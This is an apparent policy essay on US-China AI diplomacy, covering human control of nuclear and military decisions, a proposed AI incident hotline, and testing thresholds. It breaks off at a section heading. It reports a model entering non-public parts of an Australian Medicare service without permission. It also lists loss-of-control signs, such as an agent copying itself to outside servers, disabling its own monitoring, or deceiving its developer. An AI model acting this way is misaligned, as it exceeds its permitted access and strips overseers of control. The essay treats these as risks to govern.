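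Results were better when experts had a specific question to answer and could quickly reach someone with authority. Akhromeyev needed an hour to change the Soviet position, while Smith led a delegation for months without knowing what his government had offered. It mattered less whether experts or political leaders went first. Scientists went first in 1958, and a private political deal came first in 1971.

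This gives some support to the view that leaders must commit first, since the delegations of 1971 lacked permission more than ideas. But Eisenhower and Khrushchev also gave their scientists a mandate, and the two leaders understood it differently. The seismologists' research kept its value after the negotiations failed, which gives some support to exchanging methods without bargaining. The sceptics are right that doubts about verification repeatedly held up agreement, but in 1988 the two governments reduced those doubts while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. These are four well-known cases from one rivalry, and personalities mattered in all of them.

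### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reagan and Gorbachev could order the experiment because their governments controlled the bombs, the test sites and the laboratories. Smirnov could negotiate about submarines that his own factories armed. Bessent and He Lifeng do not control frontier models in this way, because companies own them. The person in the United States most like Smirnov would be the head of an AI company, who has no authority to make promises for the country.

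AI also has nothing as easy to count as submarines. The 1972 agreement relied on each country's own means of observation, mainly satellites, and prohibited deliberate concealment. Anyone can copy a model's weights onto other machines, and satellites can't detect it. Inspectors could count chips and data centres to estimate a country's computing power, but that would only roughly indicate what its models can do. A closer parallel is the seismologists' problem of inferring something hidden from an ambiguous signal. Their problem was easier in one respect, because the rock under Nevada stayed the same while they studied it, whereas AI systems keep changing.

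AI's faster pace is the hardest difference to get around. Nitze objected to a ten-year limit on missiles because developing and deploying a new weapon took at least ten years, so the limit would restrain very little. AI companies replace their best models within months. The two governments took 16 years to reach verification terms for the test-ban treaty that both would ratify, and the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification. Negotiators on AI would need a way to revise definitions and measurements between summits. The SALT agreements had a modest version of this in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials worked out procedures and discussed compliance.

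## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

The US and Chinese presidents have stated a rule about AI on only one subject, the role people must play in military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated it for nuclear weapons in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi extended it to military action in general two years later in Shenzhen. Both versions depend on words such as "control" and "major", which are as vague as "significantly", the word Nixon and Brezhnev left their professors to define.

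### The wording

After Lima, the two governments published almost the same rule on human control of nuclear weapons. It appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and at the end of a long sentence about AI governance in Xinhua's Chinese account. The Chinese grammar also allows a slightly different reading, in which the leaders keep to an existing decision that humans control nuclear weapons. Xinhua's English version, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), removes the doubt by adding "instead of AI".

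The American readout then says that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account has no equivalent sentence. So in 2024 Beijing was willing to publish a rule about nuclear weapons but unwilling to publish even a mild remark about the rest of its armed forces.

| Occasion | Source | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | White House | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use |
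| Lima, 2024 | Xinhua | "human control, instead of AI", over the same decision | Nuclear use |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Bessent, in The Straits Times | AI not "to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major military action |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Xinhua, in Rediff | "ensure that AI remains under human control" | All AI |

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima rule but requires less human control. He told CNBC that people should "always be involved" in military decisions, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. He also spoke of decisions "that SI makes" (SI is Trump's name for AI), which suggests that a machine may make the decision as long as a person takes part.

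The Chinese wording doesn't mention the military, so Xi's sentence alone doesn't show that he agreed to anything about military AI. He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September when discussing AI development in general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), and Chinese diplomats have repeated the phrase since 2023. The wording is still compatible with Bessent's account, and Fudan University cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had considered autonomous weapons as a topic for the Beijing summit in May.

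No joint text of the Shenzhen point had appeared by December 5. At the summit on November 19, the two leaders issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. One of its four points reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, though the leaders could have repeated the Lima rule in one more line. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), it also has no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with it.

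### How Xi came to agree in Lima

The United States had wanted this promise for at least two years. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

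Beijing was resisting nuclear talks of any kind. The two governments held a round in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The Geneva meeting on AI probably didn't address nuclear decisions. *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, a Reuters report published by Asia Financial, noted that the meeting was not believed to have touched on the subject, which counts against the claim that it produced the Lima sentence. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a Seoul conference's text on military AI, which also dealt with human control of nuclear weapons.

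Two months later Xi agreed to the rule. When reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan what had changed, he declined to speak for the Chinese (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). When a reporter remarked that the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, Sullivan replied only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside." Officials must have prepared the wording in the year between the two summits, but neither government has revealed who drafted it.

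The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves out the American wording about informing and executing that decision. This probably made it easier for China to agree. A promise of human control over everything that informs the decision would have given Americans grounds to ask how China's warning satellites and command centres work. The Chinese leadership also gave up almost nothing by agreeing, since a party that guards its command of the armed forces so closely would be very unlikely to hand control of nuclear weapons to a machine.

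Timing may have helped too. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told Reuters that China wanted to avoid turmoil in the relationship before Trump took office. Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would continue the agreement.

### What each country's own rules require

The United States has since withdrawn one of its own rules on the subject. A month before Lima, the Biden administration had issued a national security memorandum on AI, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* connects to the agreement with Xi. The accompanying guidance included the Posture Review's nuclear rule in a list of prohibited uses of AI. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it orders officials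 to write a classified annex.

Trump probably had no plan to automate nuclear launches. His staff were replacing a whole set of Biden-era rules that happened to include the nuclear prohibition. Congress had also declared in the defence law of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But the Lima promise doesn't require either country to have a written rule, so an American president could drop the executive branch's clearest published ban without breaking the promise.

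For other weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), but doesn't specify which level is appropriate. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

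The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An officer could meet that standard by watching a weapon attack and stopping it after the first mistake. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the memorandum as one of two signs that the administration was becoming more careful, whereas the privacy group EPIC titled its analysis *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

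American military planners expect humans to do less in targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that staff had received deadlines for the work.

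China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09. Its position is clearest in the papers it has submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it proposed to ban weapons that have all of five features: they are lethal, they work without human control for a whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to do things that people didn't expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and the proposal would allow other autonomous weapons as long as they stay under human control, which includes a person's ability to suspend them at any time.

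China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. That policy predates AI in command systems and does not address it. The Pentagon believes China is working towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land, which would leave its leaders much less time to think.

Both governments' documents thus allow a fairly weak kind of human control, in which the machine acts and a person can interrupt it. If the presidents meant this kind of control in Shenzhen, they agreed on something both militaries could mostly accept already.

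### A warning system and ten minutes to decide

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports incoming missiles. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. After the military detects the launch and briefs the president, less than ten minutes may remain for a decision.

An order from the president satisfies the Lima rule. It also satisfies Bessent's version, because a human is involved, and on a plain reading it satisfies Xi's too. None of the three limits how much the president relies on the software.

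In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. His job was only to inform the people with the power to launch, so the Soviet Union could have replaced him with software without breaking a rule like the one agreed in Lima. The older American formula would have protected his post because it also covers actions that inform the decision to launch.

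A short calculation with invented numbers shows why that post matters. Let the chance of a nuclear attack on any day be one in a million. The warning system detects every attack, and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is

(1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 0.09

So ten out of eleven alarms from this highly accurate system would be false. Now suppose a separate radar also reports missiles, and that it errs one time in 1,000, independently of the first system. The chance that the attack is real rises to 99 percent. A president therefore needs to know whether two instruments have independently detected missiles. If the AI system merges their data into a single warning, the president can't tell, and may treat one error as two pieces of evidence. In a crisis, an attack would be more likely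 even before an alarm, so any alarm, including a false one, would be more believable.

An engineer could reduce the danger by displaying the radar reading separately and keeping an officer in place to question it. Neither presidential statement calls for these measures.

### A drone swarm approved at launch

If a commander approves an attack by 500 drones on a naval base, the drones may pick their own targets after launch. The Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons doesn't apply to this attack, since the drones carry no nuclear weapons.

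Bessent's remarks support at least three standards for human involvement. He said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", and the commander's approval meets that standard. He also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major actions, which suggests that people must keep some role after launch. If people must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, someone would have to review each target.

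Reviewing each target would take many operators. If the drones find 500 targets in ten minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check one, the commander needs 25 operators, all with working radio links. The enemy would try to jam those links.

The two countries' policies differ on what should happen when a commander loses contact with an autonomous weapon. Under US Directive 3000.09, the weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for new instructions. A swarm that attacks one harbour for one hour could probably meet that requirement without a radio link. It would struggle to meet the standard in China's 2022 paper, because a commander who has lost contact can't suspend the attack. China might reply that a drone programmed to stop when it loses contact is still under human control, but such a drone is easy to defeat.

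Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May that he could see a future in which AI determines the targets. He said humans would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend". On that view, people exercise control mainly before the battle, when they test the weapon and decide where to send it.

### An automatic reply to a cyberattack

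Software guarding a military network detects an intruder and, within seconds, disables the foreign server the intruder is using. An officer switched the software on earlier, but nobody approved this particular response.

The Lima statement doesn't cover disabling a server, even one that turns out to support the other country's nuclear command system, because that isn't a decision to use a nuclear weapon. The other government might still think its rival was blinding it before an attack.

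Bessent's broadest phrase would require a person to take part in the response, but a few seconds is too short for a useful review. His narrower phrase would apply the rule only to a major action, and the software can't determine in advance how much damage its action will do. Directive 3000.09 doesn't resolve the question for the United States either, because it exempts cyber weapons.

A workable rule would let each military's software disconnect or repair its own side's computers automatically, but require a person to approve anything it did to a computer elsewhere. This would slow counterattacks somewhat and defence hardly at all. The two militaries would still have to deal with attacks routed through servers in a third country or through a private company's computers.

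### Terms that need a definition

VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as warning that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that analysts lacked concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. The table lists questions that officers and engineers would have to settle. The possible answers are invented.

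| Term | What is unclear | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether it includes the advice before an order, or an order given in advance | Every step from assessing a warning to confirming the launch order |
| Control | Whether a person must approve an action or only be able to stop it | A person approves each group of targets; the weapon stops after five minutes without contact |
| Major action | Whether to measure it by weapon, number, target or damage | Any attack with more than 50 armed drones |
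| Time for review | How long a person gets, and with what information | At least two minutes, with each sensor's data shown separately |
| Permitted uses in command systems | Which tasks AI may do | Translation and maintenance, but not judging whether an attack has begun |
| AI | Whether it includes older software that follows fixed rules | Any software that can choose an action without a person |

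"Decision" may be the hardest of these terms to define for nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act. But if a leader ordered a computer to launch automatically once the capital was destroyed, a lawyer could argue that a human had made the decision in advance, and Lima's wording doesn't rule out that interpretation.

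Definitions for other weapons are no easier to settle, even within one country. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means as the Pentagon puts more AI into its weapons.

Experts could draft most of the table, but the presidents or their envoys would have to settle some definitions, such as what counts as a major action. If it meant any strike on another state's territory, Chinese officials could say that the rule didn't cover an attack on Taiwan, because China regards the island as part of its own territory. Taiwan is where Americans would most want the rule to apply. A threshold based on the number of drones would avoid this problem but limit whichever military relies more on large swarms.

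### What the promises are worth

MacCarthy and Schonander value the Lima statement because each country would keep humans in control whatever the other did. A critic could say this makes the statement nearly empty, since the governments announced what they were already doing and gave each other no way to check it. Sullivan said there was no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and defended the statement as a place to start. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a similar criticism of the nuclear line in the Shenzhen declaration, calling it positive but adding, "We need much more than rhetoric."

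Restating an existing policy can still be useful if someone might later want to change it. A Chinese general who proposes automating part of the launch process must now explain why this doesn't contradict Xi. That is a real obstacle in a system where officials cite the leader so carefully, though outsiders will never see whether it stops such proposals. The American evidence is less encouraging, because less than two years after Lima the White House rescinded the guidance that contained its nuclear prohibition. When two countries follow a rule for separate reasons, each can drop it without telling the other.

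The two governments could at least promise to publish their rules on human control and to give notice before changing them. Each could check the other's compliance by reading what it publishes. Beijing could currently learn more about American plans from Bloomberg's account of the targeting doctrine than from any US announcement at Shenzhen.

Checking what soldiers actually do is much harder. An inspector who examines a drone can't see whether it waits for a person's approval, and a technician could change the software an hour after the inspector leaves. Computer records would be more informative. They could show, for example, that operators had accepted a thousand recommendations in a row after spending two seconds on each, which would mean their control was nominal. But the records would also show how the military chooses its targets, so neither side would hand them over in peacetime. After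 an accident, a government might release a few to show that it had not intended an attack.

Human control is somewhat easier to verify for nuclear weapons, because there are fewer of them and trained crews handle many of the launchers. Each side could demonstrate, on equipment without real codes, which steps in a launch need a person's hand. The other side's engineers could then question what they saw, though the demonstration wouldn't prove that the real system works the same way. The Shenzhen rule would need checks on thousands of cheap weapons whose software changes constantly, and both militaries have the strongest reasons to automate those weapons.

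## Warning each other of AI incidents

When software does something nobody ordered, the government responsible for it may have very little time to persuade a rival that the action wasn't an attack. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for such cases. As of December 5, there was no public sign that it was working.

The two governments have published almost nothing about the channel's design. Bessent first described it as a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November he called it a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which reports that remark, found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which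 incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. The few public details all come from Bessent, as China has published only the agreement to set up the channel.

### Which events count

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1971, when they signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might go off. They also promised to warn each other if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. Except for planned launches, these duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged that for itself.

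*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an AI version of this agreement that could include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Trump's refusal to share with China makes such notice unlikely. But the agreement's word "unexplained" is worth copying, because a government often won't know at first why an AI system misbehaved.

Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Melanie Sisson of Brookings has a broader list that covers accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks using AI. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They would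 leave out attacks that clearly come from a state and slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

An emergency line can reasonably leave out slow problems. Excluding state attacks is harder, because investigators can take weeks to trace an intrusion, and the victim most needs the line before they finish. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

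### How severe an incident must be

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Officials could define a threshold like that with numbers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares existing examples. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union's rules for financial firms are much stricter, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

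But the sender often can't see the harm. A company in California may notice in its logs that an agent has left its test environment, while only the hospital in Chengdu knows that its computers have stopped working. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a warning in three cases, even before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a system. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox.

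When tested on ten incidents, the framework classed five as needing international coordination, two as needing a lesser alert and three as needing neither. One of those three involved military targeting, which the framework excluded because existing AI rules exempt military systems. A US-China channel with the same exemption would miss some of the incidents most likely to cause conflict.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, has developed another way to act before harm occurs. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) explains that this approach applies intelligence agencies' "indications and warning" methods to loss of control over AI. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a loss of control, then watch for them. If the two governments agreed on a list of signs, it might include an AI agent copying itself to an outside server or switching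 off its own monitoring.

A low threshold would produce many more messages, and staff could start ignoring them. The governments could instead send a routine note for any escape or intrusion and an urgent alert for one that is still spreading or has reached a vital service.

### Who must report at home

Triolo's point that both countries need domestic reporting rules applies whatever the threshold. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of 2026's AI intrusions came to light only because companies reported themselves.

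California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the federal government. According to Gomez and colleagues, most incidents count under the law only after they have caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

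China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant incident, and most other network operators have had four hours. But those rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network. They would help Beijing learn that an American agent had disrupted a Chinese hospital, but wouldn't necessarily require a Chinese company to report that its agent had broken into a hospital in Ohio.

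Air accident investigators offer a useful precedent. They examine near misses without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines have less reason to hide them. An AI company that expects a lawsuit will probably consult its lawyers before calling the government. Al-Sayed, by contrast, worries that a channel between states could let companies escape responsibility for their failures. A law could address both concerns by barring prosecutors from using a promptly filed report itself as evidence, while leaving the company liable for what happened.

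Company reports would still miss some incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* cites state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism. Each government would need to combine company reports with its own agencies' findings.

### Who answers

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat at a round-the-clock desk takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or five or six to allow for leave. If each shift has an engineer and an interpreter, each country needs about ten people, not counting supervisors.

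Triolo thinks the channel will need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. Elmgren and Koh would put the State Department in charge on the American side, supported by the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar line to Moscow. The testing centre has agreements to evaluate the leading American companies' models, so it should know whom to call, although its small budget would make overnight staffing difficult. In China, Elmgren and Koh would pair the foreign ministry with the internet regulator, or let the regulator lead.

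Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test a model are usually not the ones who can give orders. The AI dialogue has the same problem, since neither Bessent's office nor He Lifeng's normally handles computer emergencies. The Chinese regulator may have the most direct access to Xi, because his chief of staff, Cai Qi, oversees it.

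Elmgren and Koh want civilians to run the line, because political disputes so often disrupt military contacts. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a military hotline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. He worries that one country's automated cyber defences could provoke the other's too quickly for people to intervene. There are good reasons to have both lines, but the person who first notices an intrusion may not know which one to use. The American centre that communicates with Moscow has a State Department director and, traditionally, an Air Force officer as deputy. An AI desk could likewise have a military officer on duty to pass messages between the two lines.

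### What a message contains, and how fast it must arrive

That American centre dates from a September 1987 agreement. The United States put its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry. Satellite links between them carried text and faxes. The centres were first used to send the notices of missile launches required by earlier agreements, including the one from 1971. Staff used short messages in fixed formats, which take less time to translate and leave less room for poorly chosen words. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the link to cyber incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

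An AI message could follow a similar format, naming the model and the company, the time the incident began, and the network addresses the agent is using. Jiang would let the sender say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The sender should also say whether anyone has stopped the agent, how the other side can block it, and when the next update will come.

The blocking instructions matter because any attacker can claim to have had an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion by an American model is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Washington tells them it was an accident. With invented numbers, if Washington would say so after 90 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks, the chance of an attack is still

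0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47 percent

Now suppose the message includes instructions that do shut the agent out, and that Washington would send them after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks. The chance that the incident was an attack then falls to 10 percent. The instructions are most reassuring when they arrive early, because an attacker that had already copied everything it wanted would lose little by sending them.

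Existing lines may be too slow for that. According to Elmgren and Koh, officials must give 48 hours' notice for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries have had since 2008. In the scenarios Sisson and Jiang consider, such as AI interfering with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. A sensible rule would require a government to send a first message within an hour of learning of an urgent incident, even if most of the fields are marked "unknown", and a fuller one within 24 hours.

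### The Medicare breach, if the portal had been Chinese

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

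Chan expects the trigger for a warning to be serious physical or economic harm. Under that rule, Washington wouldn't have had to send one even if the portal had belonged to the Chinese government and the incident channel had already existed, because no hospital closed and, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient's records leaked. If Chinese technicians had later found the traces, they would have seen that an American company's software had entered a state health system and that nobody had told them.

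Triolo's trigger for a warning is unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, so under it Washington would have had to send one even though the damage was slight. Whether a 24-hour deadline would have helped depends on when the 24 hours begin. The dates in this table are invented, except for the months in which the breach occurred and was reported to a government.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Warning due |
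|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 15 | June 16 |
| The company notices | June 20 | June 21 |
| The company tells the US government | September 10 | September 11 |

Nobody can promise to meet the June 16 deadline, because the company may not notice the breach in time. Washington could easily promise to meet the last deadline, but then a warning almost three months after the breach would count as on time. The June 21 deadline is the useful one, and meeting it requires a law that makes the company report within hours of noticing, so that officials have time to check the facts and write to Beijing.

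Neither country's existing rules would clearly have led to such a report. The breach injured nobody, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered it unless the model had also deceived OpenAI. The Chinese operator would have had to notice the intrusion and judge it significant, which is unlikely if no personal data had leaked.

Washington would also have been tempted to keep quiet. In September it was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and a warning would have meant admitting that an American model had broken into a Chinese government system, perhaps without anyone there noticing. A government has little reason to report an incident it expects to stay hidden. Warnings about minor intrusions would be less embarrassing if both countries routinely sent several a year.

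### Authentication, secrets and waking the president

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter line. American and Soviet negotiators signed the memorandum creating it in Geneva on June 20, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy sent urgent messages by telegram. Ruhl quotes Anatoly Dobrynin's recollection of hoping that the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on his way to Western Union.

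The memorandum's annex specified a duplex telegraph circuit, which can carry messages in both directions at once, from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. It also specified a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup and for coordination between the operators. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side translated what it received. Each country prepared the coding tapes for its own outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered the tapes by hand in the other capital. A message that decoded properly had therefore almost certainly come from the other government's terminal.

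An AI incident channel could use the same principle, with encryption keys that officials exchange in person. Written messages are safer than calls because software can now imitate a president's voice. The channel should not rely on the ordinary internet, which a runaway AI agent might be disrupting. IST has been promoting Catalink, a project to build a crisis communications system that can withstand such disruption.

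A warning can give away secrets. If American officials explain how an agent got into a Chinese network, Chinese hackers may be able to use the same weakness against American networks. A Chinese reply describing what the victim noticed would also show what the victim's defences can detect. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects such information, and Chan suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. The sender could give network addresses and times but leave out the method of entry until engineers have fixed the weakness. *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly separates exchanging information about vulnerabilities from reporting incidents.

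Most messages shouldn't reach the presidents. Sisson would tell them quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. A duty officer therefore needs a written rule for when to wake the president. Under such a rule, the officer could wake the president if, for instance, an agent has reached a nuclear or national power network, engineers haven't stopped it within an hour, or the other government has put forces on alert. Without a rule, a junior officer would have to decide alone and might well wait for more information.

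The 1963 US-Soviet hotline memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The nuclear risk reduction centres, agreed in 1987, handle routine notices. A new US-China channel for AI incidents may also need to connect to a leaders' line. The two presidents have had one since 1998, although China hasn't always answered it.

### Lines that went unanswered

On April 1, 2001, a US Navy spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the hotline went unanswered both then and after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Kurt Campbell, Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the line had rung for hours in an empty room.

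On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. The Defense Telephone Link was still in service, but China's defence ministry refused the call and said afterwards that the United States hadn't created a proper atmosphere for talking.

In September 2026 the two governments said they would conclude a memorandum between their militaries on crisis communication and prevention, but CBS News found that the Chinese summary gave little detail. By December 5 there was no public report that it had been signed. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans could place the call or the request, but nobody in Beijing would take it, so faster equipment wouldn't have helped. The memorandum would need to name an office that must acknowledge a message within a fixed time, even if it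 can only confirm receipt.

Sceptics can fairly argue that China would ignore an AI line too. One common explanation for its silence is that Chinese officials don't answer until their leaders have decided what to say, which can take many hours. Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists think crisis lines encourage the Americans to take more risks, and compare the lines to seat belts that lead drivers to go faster.

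A rival could also falsely report that an AI agent has escaped, to see how the other side's defenders react or to make them shut down something useful. Defenders can limit this danger by checking their own logs after each message and taking no drastic step until they have found the agent. They would also need to tolerate some honest mistakes, or both governments would stop sending early reports.

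Supporters of the channel answer that using a line when little is at stake teaches staff how to respond. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of their IST article, *Before the first AI crisis*, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies. Operators have tested the Moscow hotline around the clock since 1963, often with passages of literature. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading for a damaged US ship were only going to investigate.

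Washington and Moscow have kept exchanging notices even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia used the risk reduction centres, whose staff routinely handled such notices, to notify the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at the city of Dnipro.

Routine contact with China has a weaker record. The two militaries had held regular maritime safety talks since 1998, but Beijing cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks have since resumed, and the military line has sometimes worked. Ruhl mentions that American officials reportedly used it in 2020 to calm Chinese fears of a surprise attack.

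Routine use also has a benefit that doesn't depend on trusting China. As long as Beijing often leaves calls unanswered, Washington can learn very little from its silence in a crisis. If Chinese operators had acknowledged every test message for a year, Washington could infer from an unanswered one that something had changed, though it would still have to find out whether a cable had broken or the operators had been ordered not to reply.

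## Model tests, capability thresholds and verification

An incident channel is for AI systems that have already gone wrong. Finding a danger earlier requires testing a model before its developer releases it. In the November speech that The Straits Times reported, Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for such testing. The presidents could easily agree that companies should test dangerous models, but they couldn't sensibly decide how many attempts a tester should give a model to break into a server. Changing that number alone can make a reassuring result alarming.

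### What testers do

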